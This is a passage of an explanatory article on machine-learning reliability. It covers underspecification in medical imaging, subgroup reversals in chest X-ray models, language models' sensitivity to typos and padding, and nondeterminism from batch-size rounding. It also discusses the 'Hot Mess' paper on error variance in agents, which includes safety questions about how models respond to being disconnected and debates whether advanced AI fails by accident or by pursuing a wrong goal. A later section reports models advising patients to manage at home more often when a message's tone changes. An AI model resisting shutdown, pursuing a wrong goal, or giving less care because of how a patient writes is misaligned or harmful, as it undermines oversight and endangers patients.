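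A neural network has millions of unknown numbers, so there are many more ways for this to happen. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, using the same design and training data for each. The networks differed only in the random numbers that set some of their weights before the last stage of training. They performed about equally well on the usual test. Their AUROCs varied more on photographs from a type of camera that was not in the training data, and the smaller number of photographs (287 instead of 3,712) does not fully explain the increase. Two of the networks had nearly identical calibration on every type of camera in the training data but clearly different calibration on the new one.

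The effect can be much larger on ordinary photographs. Fifty ImageNet classifiers that differed only in their random starting numbers averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies of the images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The evidence from ten skin-condition models was weaker. Their accuracy varied more within some skin types than overall, but chance could explain this for all but one skin type, and the researchers call that result exploratory.

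Underspecification also makes it harder to tell which of two models is better, since a different random start might have reversed the result. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) adds this source of variation to an earlier statistical analysis of medical imaging papers. The earlier analysis found that in 86% of classification papers, the claim to outperform a rival method had more than a 5% chance of being false. With the extra variation included, such claims need more evidence.

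Removing a shortcut like the ink lowers a model's score on the usual test, so developers have a reason to leave it in. If the problem is underspecification instead, a model that works at the new hospital may already be among the equally good candidates, and developers can use extra tests to look for it without giving up accuracy on the usual test.

### Better at the old hospital, usually better at the new one

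When candidate models have clearly different test scores, those scores can help predict which will do better on new data. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical methods to large neural networks, on pairs of old and new test data. On most pairs, the models were less accurate on the new data, but those that did best on the old data also did best on the new data.

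The researchers put both accuracies through $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. A straight line then explained 99.6% of the variation between models on the rebuilt ImageNet test set and 98.4% on satellite images from later years.

A line can arise if, for example, the new data have a weaker signal or more noise, so that every model's transformed accuracy shrinks to 0.7 times its old value. A model with 95% accuracy on the old data has a transformed value of 1.64, which shrinks to 1.15, or 87.5% accuracy. A model with 90% falls to 81.5%. The two models lose different amounts of accuracy but keep their order. Miller and colleagues proved that something similar happens to linear classifiers in an artificial setting where the data also move in a random direction. A random direction, like random noise added to a photograph,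 hardly ever lines up with a model's weights. If someone picks the direction to harm particular models, the line can disappear.

One exception to the line is detecting tumors in tissue slides from a hospital that supplied no training data. Hospitals stain and scan their slides differently. Models with 95% accuracy on slides from the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on slides from the new one. This spread remained after averaging each model over ten training runs, so a hospital can't choose a model by its published score alone.

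### Groups of patients for whom the better model is worse

Even where the line holds on average, it may not hold for every group of patients. Suppose model A is right for 850 of 1,000 patients at a new hospital, and model B is right for 800. A could still be worse for a group of 300 of those patients, with 180 right answers to B's 240. This would happen if A were right for 670 of the other 700 patients and B for 560.

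Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for such groups with a method called OODSelect ("OOD" stands for out-of-distribution, meaning data from a new setting). For chest X-rays, they trained 1,800 models on four image collections to decide whether an X-ray shows anything abnormal. They then ran the models on 71,433 X-rays from another institution and recorded which images each model got right. Across all these images, the correlation between the models' accuracy on the old data and on the new data was 0.85.

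OODSelect searches for a subset of a chosen size that makes the correlation between models' performance on the old data and on the subset as low as possible. Trying every subset would take too long, so the method gives each image a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts all the weights in small steps, as training adjusts a network. A penalty keeps the total weight near the chosen size. For a subset of 30,000 X-rays, the correlation was −0.99, so models that did better on the old data almost always did worse on these images.

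In MIT's January 2026 announcement of the work, *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Jarvis (2026) quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, who leads the group, as saying that the best model on average "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". The paper supports a weaker claim. The percentages are the size of the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower, which ranges from 6% for a set of sketches to 75% for the chest X-rays. Better models tend to do worse on such a subset, but the best model is not necessarily the worst one there.

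An obvious objection is that the researchers chose the images after they knew the results. With only two models, a subset that reverses their ranking exists whenever the weaker model gets an image right that the stronger one gets wrong, so anyone could collect such images and report a reversal.

The researchers guarded against this by using 60% of the models to choose the images, 20% to tune the method, and the remaining 20% to calculate the correlations they report. The reversal also appeared, though less strongly, when the models used to choose the images had a different kind of design from those used to check the result. The correlation stayed positive in random subsets of the X-rays. These checks make it very unlikely that the reversal arose by chance from the particular models used.

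But the researchers chose the subsets and measured the reversal on the same images, so they did not show that a rule learned from some of a hospital's patients identifies others for whom the better models do worse. The chosen X-rays did differ from the rest. For instance, 68% showed certain conditions of the lining of the lungs, compared with 61% in the full set, but that difference is too small to tell a doctor which patients are at risk.

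Wrong labels could also produce a reversal. If an X-ray has the wrong label, a model that is right about 90% of such patients is scored as right only 10% of the time, while a model that is right about 70% is scored as right 30% of the time. This would happen with any model, so testing other models would not reveal the problem. Salaudeen and colleagues tried to rule out bad labels by checking the images that models most often got wrong, and found correlations mostly near zero. This is a weak test, because when nearly every model fails on an image, there is hardly any difference between models to correlate. Wrong labels on only some of the 55,000 X-rays in the largest subset could be enough, since a strongly reversed group could outweigh many images with no reversal. A looser or stricter labeling rule at the new hospital would have a similar effect.

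The cause matters to a hospital choosing a model, because higher-scoring models will harm some patients if they rely on shortcuts, but are still the right choice if the labels are wrong. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that errors in the data, combined with many irrelevant features, can also be enough to make the correlation negative, and that shortcuts can make this more likely. The MIT result is good evidence that an average can hide large groups of images on which higher-scoring models do worse, but weaker evidence that shortcuts are the reason.

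The main experiment used only research models, none of which was in use at a hospital. The researchers also tested models that combine images and text, without training them on the task. On the chosen chest X-rays, the correlation for these models was 0.94, with no reversal. The researchers warn against treating this as a sign of robustness, because both sets of X-rays may have been new to these models, or both may have been in their training data.

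### What a hospital can find out in advance

OODSelect can only find a problem once the correct diagnoses from the new hospital are available. Other methods estimate a model's accuracy from unlabeled images, for example from its confidence. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a comparison of such methods, found that they fail on groups defined by a strong link between the answer and an irrelevant feature, where a model relies on that feature as a shortcut. They ranked accuracies fairly well on groups without such a link.

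It is more dependable to test the model on local patients with known diagnoses, and to report results for separate groups as well as the average. This takes many patients if the disease is rare. The 3,807 Indiana X-rays included only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the jointly trained model's AUROC could only be estimated as between 0.745 and 0.885.

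## Language models given the same question in different words

A language model may answer a question correctly in one form and wrongly in another, even when the changes don't affect the correct answer. People rarely type a question exactly as it appears in a benchmark. They make typos, leave double spaces and use their own phrasing. Anyone can make such changes by accident, whereas the changes that mislead image classifiers take a deliberate search to find.

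### Eight benchmarks with altered questions

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered the questions in eight widely used benchmarks and tested eight models on them. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and six open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, from the Llama and Qwen families. Six of the benchmarks are multiple-choice tests of general knowledge, science, mathematics and logic.

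The table shows four of the models. The first row gives average accuracy on the original multiple-choice questions, and the other rows give how many percentage points accuracy fell under the most harmful change of each kind.

| Change to the prompt (the text given to the model) | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Qwen3 32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 78.6% | 74.0% | 81.5% | 43.5% |
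| Word-level: typos, split or merged words, extra spaces, missing words such as "of" | 6.5 | 9.3 | 7.5 | 9.4 |
| Padding: five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end | 1.9 | 0.8 | 5.4 | 21.6 |
| Added context: a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory rewording | 1.6 | 4.8 | 0.8 | 14.8 |
| Paraphrase: other words or another sentence structure | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it did very little intermediate work before answering. Its figures are therefore a lower bound on what it can do.

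The researchers used GPT-5 to check whether the correct answers still held after the four changes most likely to affect them: typos, missing words, merged words and split words. GPT-5 flagged five of 2,400 altered questions as having lost information needed for the answer, for instance because a phrase like "greater than" was damaged. Three experts labeled a smaller sample, and their labels matched GPT-5's in 94% of cases.

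Word-level changes lowered every model's accuracy by 6.5 to 9.4 points, and the drop was only slightly smaller for the largest models than for the smallest. But in the typo setting, each word had a 50% chance of getting a typo, so the result applies to badly garbled messages rather than ones with a single typo. For two of the open-weight models, accuracy fell fairly steadily as the researchers added more typos.

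Paraphrases did little harm to any model except GPT-5. However, another language model, GPT-4o, wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues note that such text may be more standardized than what people write, and so easier for a model. The results may therefore understate the effect of people's own rewording.

The changes also affected which model scored higher. Qwen3 8B beat the smaller Qwen3 4B on the original questions, 78.5% to 75.7%, but lost 62.0% to 68.5% with quotation marks around the prompt. Across all the benchmarks and perturbations, a single change altered the order of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. That figure includes swaps between models with nearly equal scores, which a small amount of noise could also produce.

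HumanEval, one of the other two benchmarks, tests short computer programs written by the model. Word-level changes cut Qwen3 32B's success rate from 37.2% to 0.9%, mainly because the model copied the broken words into its code. A program that refers to "numbe r" won't run, even if its logic is correct.

### Separating hard questions from unlucky wordings

Some questions are hard for a model in any wording. To measure the effect of wording separately, Romanou and colleagues split the variation in correctness into two parts. Let $Y_{ij}$ be 1 if the model answers question $i$ correctly in wording $j$, and 0 if not. Let $p_i$ be the share of wordings in which it answers question $i$ correctly. With $n$ questions and the same number of wordings for each,

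$$\operatorname{Var}(Y)=\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(p_i)}_{\text{difficulty}}+\underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i(1-p_i)}_{\text{wording}}$$

The difficulty part is large if the model gets some questions right in nearly every wording and others wrong in nearly every wording. The wording part is large if the model often gets the same question right in one wording and wrong in another. Brittleness is the wording part divided by the total.

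Suppose a model answers four questions in four wordings each:

| Question | Correct in each wording | $p_i$ | $p_i(1-p_i)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| D | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0.1875 |

Nine of the 16 answers are right, a proportion of 0.5625, so the total variance is 0.5625 × 0.4375 = 0.246. The variance due to wording is the average of the last column, 0.109, and the remaining 0.137 comes from difficulty. The model's brittleness is 0.109 / 0.246, or 44%.

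A user who tried several wordings would notice that the answers to C and D are unreliable, but would get no warning about B.

In Brittlebench, wording accounted for roughly half of the variance for most of the open-weight models, and for more than a quarter for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. These shares don't measure how often a model is wrong. Suppose a model answers 98 of 100 questions correctly in every wording and the other two correctly in half of the wordings. Only 1% of its answers are wrong, but its brittleness is 51%, higher than in the example above.

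Guessing also raises brittleness. A model that picked among four options at random would have a brittleness close to 100% over many wordings, even if the wording had no effect on it. The researchers ran each wording only once, so their figures include random variation between identical runs as well as the effect of wording, and they treat them as upper limits. This matters for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions on which more than half of the variance came from wording. Romanou and colleagues suggest that models now have similar knowledge of such material, which leaves robustness as the main difference between them. But guessing on the hardest questions could produce the same result.

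### Why a typo can change an answer

A typo that a reader barely notices can change a model's input considerably, because the model receives tokens rather than letters. A common word such as "explains" may be a single token. The misspelling "expkains" has no token of its own, so the tokenizer splits it into smaller pieces, perhaps "exp", "k" and "ains". The model must then infer the word from pieces that rarely occurred together in its training data.

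Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, showed that a model's answer can change when the same text is split into different tokens. The word "probable", for example, can reach a model as one token or as "prob" followed by "able". The researchers split the same prompts in different ways and gave them to OLMo-2 7B, an open model, always taking the most probable next token so that sampling could not cause any differences. Some splits produced a correct solution where the usual split had failed, and others did the reverse. During training, the model's internal representations of the different splits moved closer together in most layers, but they never became identical.

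Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, tested actual typos and altered one word in ten, a much lower rate than in Brittlebench. Qwen3.5 9B solved 84.5% of the original problems in GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math. It solved 70.6% when one letter in each altered word was replaced with that of a neighboring key, and 56.9% when two adjacent letters were swapped. It still solved 84.0% when filler such as "um" was added, so longer prompts do not explain the drops.

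The number of pieces doesn't fully explain the damage either. In a test of Llama 3.3 70B on 100 problems, errors typical of scanned text broke words into more pieces than swapped letters did, but accuracy fell from 95% to 91% with the scanning errors and to 79% with the swapped letters. Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to swapped letters producing unusual pieces, while scanning errors produce pieces that were common in the model's training data.

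The unusual pieces also affect how the model uses the rest of the prompt. At each step, a language model calculates how much weight to give each earlier token, a mechanism called attention. Damaged words often received more attention than their share of the prompt. To test whether this caused the errors, the researchers applied the attention pattern from the clean prompt to the damaged one. Accuracy became clearly worse in three of four models, because the model now gave heavy weight to the wrong tokens. Restoring only the clean tokens' representations clearly helped one model. Restoring both the attention pattern and the representations recovered 45% to 71% of the lost accuracy in three of the models.

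A few of the swaps in math problems altered numbers, and turning 48 into 84 changes the correct answer, so some of the loss in accuracy is not brittleness. When a swap altered a number, 77% of the answers that had been right became wrong, compared with 33% when it did not. The 33% figure is the fairer measure of the effect of a typo, and it is still high.

Correcting the typos first didn't reliably restore accuracy. On one set of reading questions, a spell-checker recovered 30% of the lost accuracy when the typos were wrong-key errors, but lowered accuracy further when they were swapped letters. Asking Llama 3.1 8B to correct the text itself cut its accuracy on the reading questions from 73% to 13%, because it rewrote the passages the questions were about.

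Unusual tokens explain only part of the Brittlebench results. They explain why typos do more harm than paraphrases, which use ordinary words. But quotation marks, which are also ordinary tokens, hurt several of the open-weight models more than typos did. Nobody has yet given a tested explanation for this.

### Medical advice that changes with a patient's typing

Sensitivity to wording matters more when the question is whether to see a doctor. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) used 61 cancer cases, each with a patient message, all written by GPT-4, and 147 health questions that people had posted on Reddit. They altered each text in nine ways, including adding typos or extra spaces, capitalizing every letter, and rewriting it in an uncertain or dramatic tone. GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3, and the medical model Palmyra-Med, all from 2024 or earlier, then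 replied to the texts. The smaller Llama model recorded whether each reply advised the patient to manage at home, visit a clinician, or get a test or other resource.

The replies were sampled, so the advice sometimes changed even when the message did not. The researchers measured how much more often it changed when they perturbed the message than when they resent it unchanged. For advice on managing at home, the increase was 7.0 percentage points for typos, 6.4 for extra spaces, 9.8 for an uncertain tone and 12.9 for a dramatic one. For advice on whether to visit a clinician, the increases were smaller, between 0.9 and 5.4 points.

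When the models' advice changed, it tended toward less care. Judged against clinicians' answers, the models wrongly advised patients to manage at home 5.9 percentage points more often when the question was rewritten in dramatic language, 3.1 points more often with extra spaces, and 1.8 points more often with typos. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so a hospital that monitored only accuracy would have missed the problem. With extra spaces, the models also made about 7% more errors for female patients than for male ones.

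Gourabathina and colleagues also tested models on 1,333 medical cases, some of them in simulated conversations. In the conversations, each of seven perturbations, including one that only put the text in lowercase, lowered diagnostic accuracy by roughly 5 to 9 points.

The results for tone are harder to interpret than those for typos and spacing because a dramatic or hesitant message may contain real evidence about how a patient is doing, and a doctor might also respond to it differently. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) compares models with clinicians on cases with the same clinical content. The models changed their recommendations with the patient's gender and writing style more than the clinicians did. That suggests the models were overreacting to tone, though it doesn't show that every change in advice was a mistake. The original study is also limited because it relied on a small model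 to classify the replies and had clinicians' answers for only 80% of the cancer cases and 60% of the Reddit posts.

### How much of the sensitivity comes from the tests

Re-examination has weakened some early reports that language models are fragile. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and filled them with new names and numbers. Accuracy fell across 25 models, and adding one irrelevant clause to a problem lowered it by up to 65%. Many readers took this as proof of the paper's conclusion that language models do not really reason.

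Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the comparison on 20 open-weight models, using statistics that account for differences between individual problems. Only 8 showed a significant change in accuracy. The new problems also contained larger numbers than the originals, which could make the arithmetic harder. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) used the same 100 problems and found that stronger models handle most changes of format and wording well. Of the models tested, only GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, had its performance collapse when distracting text was added to the problem.

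A broader objection is that many tests mark correct answers as wrong. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, point to two common scoring methods. One requires specific wording, so it can reject a correct answer that uses a synonym. The other compares the probabilities a model assigns to the answer options, without checking what the model would write.

The researchers tested seven models with 12 versions of the instructions. By the probability method, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 on a set of school science questions ranged from 25% to 90% across the versions, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When another language model judged whether each written answer matched the correct one, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points.

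This is strong evidence that rigid scoring can make models look brittle. But individual answers can vary even when the average is steady. Hua and colleagues also had people grade the answers to 300 questions, each in all 12 versions. For 27% of the questions, some versions led to a right answer and others to a wrong one. For GPQA, the figure was 48%. The researchers emphasize the other 73% as a sign of stability, but a user who asks a question once gets one answer, not the average.

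Tran (2026), in *perturber*, found the same pattern with a tool built at IBM for making such edits. Replacing words with others that people often confuse with them barely changed average accuracy, but it changed around fifty of each model's answers, about as many from right to wrong as from wrong to right.

The scoring objection partly applies to Brittlebench, which counts a multiple-choice answer only if the model puts the letter inside a particular tag. Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.7% when the prompt had quotation marks around it and included a few solved examples, although random guessing would score roughly 20% to 25%. Greater difficulty alone should not push a model that far below chance. More likely, the model often failed to give an answer in the required form. That is still a failure if a program has to read the tag, but a person might have found the right answer in the output. The largest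 drops for padding may therefore overstate how often the model was wrong.

The scoring doesn't explain everything. In a separate analysis of Claude Opus 4.5, Romanou and colleagues left out every question for which they could not extract an answer, and typos, missing words and extra spaces still lowered accuracy from 92.0% to 89.2%. This doesn't conflict with the results of Hua and colleagues, who tested different instructions and answer formats, not typos. Their finding that rewording has little effect on average agrees with the small drops for paraphrases in Brittlebench.

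### What reasoning and newer models change

Claude Opus 4.5 lost only slightly less accuracy when it reasoned step by step before answering. When Romanou and colleagues asked it to reason this way, the same three word-level changes lowered its accuracy from 93.0% to 90.6%, a loss of 2.4 points, compared with 2.8 without the reasoning. The changes also lowered the quality of the reasoning, as graded by GPT-5.

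Zhu and colleagues compared GPT-4o, a 2024 model, with GPT-5.4, a 2026 model they tested with its built-in reasoning off and on. The table gives average accuracy over four benchmarks when one word in ten has a typo.

| Model | No typos | Wrong key | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 79.8% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning on | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |

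Reasoning did not appear to remove GPT-5.4's sensitivity to typos. It seems to have increased it, and Zhu and colleagues suggest that a misread word early on can carry through a long chain of steps. The increase is uncertain, however, because each figure comes from only 400 questions, the gap between 81.5% and 75.8% is about as large as chance alone could produce, and some of the typos changed numbers in the math problems.

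GPT-5.4 without reasoning was more accurate than GPT-4o on clean text, but typos hurt it about as much. It lost 9.3 points to wrong-key typos, compared with 8.0 for GPT-4o, and 5.0 points to swapped letters, compared with 6.0. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Those newer models may do better, but on this evidence, higher accuracy on clean questions is not a reason to assume they will.

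## The same question asked twice

A language model can answer an identically worded question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. One cause is sampling, and the other is rounding in the arithmetic, which can change the output even when the program makes no random choices.

### Temperature

A language model first computes a score for every possible next token. The softmax formula then turns the scores $z_i$ into probabilities:

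$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $T$ is the temperature, a setting that the developer or user chooses. Suppose only two tokens matter, with scores of 2.0 and 1.9. At a temperature of 1, the first token is $e^{0.1}$, or 1.1, times as likely as the second, so their probabilities are 52% and 48%. At a temperature of 0.1, dividing by $T$ widens the gap between the scores from 0.1 to 1. The first token is then 2.7 times as likely, and the probabilities are 73% and 27%.

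The formula has no value at $T=0$, so "temperature zero" means the program skips the random draw and always takes the token with the highest score. If the token with a score of 2.0 leads to a wrong answer, the program selects it every time at temperature zero but avoids it in 48% of runs at a temperature of 1. Some models are most accurate at a temperature above zero. Rabanser and colleagues could not set the temperature at all for the reasoning models they tested.

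### Rounding that depends on other users

The same prompt often produces different outputs even at temperature zero, where the output should always be the same. This happens because computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the total depends on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 gives 1000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010. Each token's score is the result of a very large number of additions.

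The order can change because a server processes many users' prompts together, in a batch, to make full use of its chips. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the programs that do the arithmetic split long sums into parts differently for different batch sizes. A prompt that arrives at a busy moment may therefore have its numbers added in a different order, and the user cannot see or control this.

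*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, rejects another common explanation, that the order varies because parallel parts of a chip finish at unpredictable times. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a chip gave exactly the same result each time, but changing the batch size changed the result.

The company then gave Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 had the same first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Both are true, so a difference between runs is not in itself an error, but the model generated the rest of each text from the wording already there.

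To fix this, the company rewrote the arithmetic programs so that they add each prompt's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 texts were then identical. On a smaller model, the change increased the time to generate 1,000 short texts from 26 seconds to 55, which fell to 42 after the company improved one of the programs. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, later cut the slowdown from about 62% to 34%. The Chinese company DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it also made its own software's results independent of batch size, with little loss of speed.

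### How a rounding error changes a whole answer

Rounding errors are tiny, so they change the chosen token only when the two highest scores are almost equal. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran a small Qwen model on the same texts both one at a time and in batches of 32. The top token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps, and in every case the two highest scores were less than 0.05 apart. In a second test, there were more changes when the computer kept fewer digits. There were none with 32-bit numbers, 45 with a common 16-bit format, and 320 with bfloat16, a coarser 16-bit format widely used for language models.

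Even rare changes affect many answers, because an answer contains many tokens. In *MarginGate*, Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026) found that the top token changed at 0.48% of steps when Llama 3.1 8B solved math problems. If such changes were independent, an answer of 200 tokens would contain at least one 62% of the time. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that 53.8% of a model's answers to grade-school math problems differed somewhere between the two batch sizes. Training the model to separate its two highest scores reduced this to 38.1%, but lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 points. Chu and colleagues instead recomputed only the steps where the top two scores were close, without changing the model. For Llama 3.1 8B, recomputing 19% of the steps made every answer repeatable.

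A developer can easily miss the problem in testing. In one of Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's experiments, batch size had no effect on texts of 512 tokens, but on texts of 384 tokens, batches of 8 or 16 changed the gap between the top two scores at more than half of the steps.

These changes can also affect benchmark scores. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. For one small reasoning model, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, had a standard deviation of 9.2 percentage points across the combinations. With 32-bit arithmetic, the standard deviation was zero. The contest has only 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 points. On a set of 500 math problems, the same model's standard deviation was 1.0 points. Rounding therefore affects single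 answers and scores on short tests much more than averages over many questions.

### Errors that vary and errors that repeat

If a model gets a question wrong only some of the time, making its output repeatable means it will either always get that question right or always get it wrong. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of a model's error varies between runs by splitting the error into bias and variance.

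For a multiple-choice question, let $y$ be a list with a 1 for the correct option and a 0 for each of the others. Let $f$ be the model's answer on one run, written the same way, and let $\bar f$ be the average of $f$ over many runs. Then

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\|f-y\|^2}_{\text{error}}=\underbrace{\|\bar f-y\|^2}_{\text{bias}^2}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\|f-\bar f\|^2}_{\text{variance}}$$

The bias is the distance between the average answer and the correct one, and the variance is how much individual answers scatter around the average. The researchers define "error-incoherence" as the total variance across all questions divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same errors every time and 1 if all of its error comes from variance.

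In this example, A is the correct option:

| Share of runs that choose A, B, C, D | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0%, 100%, 0%, 0% | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 0% |
| 40%, 60%, 0%, 0% | 1.20 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 40% |
| 40%, 20%, 20%, 20% | 1.20 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 60% |

The last two rows have the same accuracy, but a user can do more to correct the errors in the last row. Asking many times and taking the most common answer would give A in the last row and B in the row above it. Hägele and colleagues confirmed part of this with OpenAI's o4-mini, where averaging the answers from several runs divided the variance by the number of runs and left the bias unchanged.

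For their main results, they replace the squared distances with a measure suited to probabilities, and they report the same patterns with both. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, usually with at least 30 runs per question. The tasks included science questions from GPQA, general-knowledge questions from MMLU, repairs to real software, and safety questions, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. On GPQA and MMLU, the solved examples in the prompt also changed between runs, so some of the variance there comes from the prompt and not from sampling.

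Variance made up a larger share of the error on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Such questions also tend to be harder, so the researchers compared runs on the same question. The share was still larger in runs with above-median reasoning than in runs with below-median reasoning, although the two groups were about equally accurate.

Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence than smaller ones on easy MMLU questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed the same or rose with model size, though the researchers describe this trend as noisy. Larger models had less bias and less variance, but on hard questions bias fell faster than variance. The same thing happened when the researchers trained small networks to imitate a step-by-step procedure for finding the lowest point of a curved surface.

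### Is variance a property of the model?

Variance depends on the settings and the weights. At temperature zero, with the same prompt and the Thinking Machines fix, any model gives the same output every time, so all of its error counts as bias. Raising the temperature brings the variance back without changing the weights. An error-incoherence figure therefore describes a model under particular settings.

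The questions may also help explain why longer reasoning goes with more varied answers. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a short chain of plausible reasoning may be able to justify only one or two of the options, while a long chain could justify any of them. Longer runs would then give more varied answers whichever model produced them, and comparing runs on the same question doesn't rule this out. The correlation still holds under this objection, so unusually long reasoning could still be a sign that another run might give a different answer.

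Another critic, RobertM, objects in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that a ratio doesn't show how large the errors are. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is almost always right, yet its error-incoherence is close to 1. RobertM also notes that for Google's Gemma 3 models, error-incoherence fell as the models got larger on four of five groups of questions. This criticism mainly targets the paper's conclusion that advanced AI is more likely to fail through accidents than by consistently pursuing a wrong goal. That conclusion goes well beyond what multiple-choice questions and software repairs can show.

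A reply from the researchers' side accepted that the original word, "incoherence", had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated the implications. It suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name. Another LessWrong post, *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, argues that even this narrower quantity combines failures with different causes and remedies. That is a fair warning for anyone trying to repair a model, but the measure still shows whether running the model again would help.

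### Small error rates over many steps

Variation matters more when a model works as an agent, because one bad step can make the whole task fail. If each step succeeds with probability $p$ and the steps are independent, a task of $n$ steps succeeds with probability $p^n$. With 99% success per step, a task of 100 steps succeeds only 37% of the time, since $0.99^{100}\approx 0.37$. Raising that to 90% would require 99.9% success per step.

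Real steps are not independent, and an agent can sometimes notice an error and correct it. If it corrected half of its failed steps, the success rate per step would rise to 99.5% and the chance of finishing the task to 61%. How often an agent corrects its errors depends on the task. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) looked at answers in which the reasoning contained at least one detected failure. On a set of math problems, reasoning models still reached the right answer in 40.8% of these cases, compared with 17.8% for models without extended reasoning. On a set of logic questions, the reasoning models did worse than the others, at 11.1% compared with 24.5%.

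Some steps also can't be undone. A user can ask a question ten times and compare the answers, but an agent that has refunded the wrong customer can't go back and try again. For this reason, Hägele and colleagues expect variance to build up over a sequence of actions unless something corrects it.

### What an average success rate hides

An agent's average success rate doesn't determine its chance of succeeding eight times in a row on the same task. Suppose an agent handles one task correctly every time and another 80% of the time, for an average of 90%. The chance of eight successes in a row is 100% for the first task and $0.8^8$, or 17%, for the second, which gives a mean of 58%. If both tasks had a success rate of 90%, the mean would be $0.9^8$, or 43%. If the agent always succeeded on nine of ten tasks and always failed on the tenth, the mean would be 90%.

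Researchers therefore run each task several times and report pass^k, the chance that all $k$ runs succeed, averaged over tasks. It is easy to confuse with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds. For the task with an 80% success rate, pass^8 is 17% and pass@8 is almost 100%.

Two benchmarks show how large the difference can be for agents. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko et al., 2026) ran 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim, 20 times each. *FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu et al., 2026) had eleven models complete 45 audit documents eight times each, and a document passed only if it met every applicable criterion.

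| Tasks | Model | Average success | Success in every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business tasks, 20 runs | Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Business tasks, 20 runs | Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Business tasks, 20 runs | Qwen3.8 27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |
| Audit documents, 8 runs | Best of the eleven | 69.2% | 44.4% |

Claude Opus 5 leads Kimi-K3 by 9 points on average success, but by 30 points on the share of tasks completed in every run. Qwen3.8 27B succeeded at least once on 89.4% of the business tasks, so for most of them it could find a solution but not repeat it dependably. Some of this variation may come from the simulated customers, whose replies could also differ between runs.

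The averages also don't show which tasks are safe to hand over. *Bank-World* (2026) ran 25 banking tasks eight times each. In one of its settings, OpenAI's Sol succeeded at least once on 20 tasks and Google's Gemini on 19, so the two look similar if one success is enough. But Sol succeeded all eight times on 8 tasks, while Gemini didn't do so on any. A bank could let Sol handle those 8 tasks with fewer checks, although Sol could still fail on a later run.

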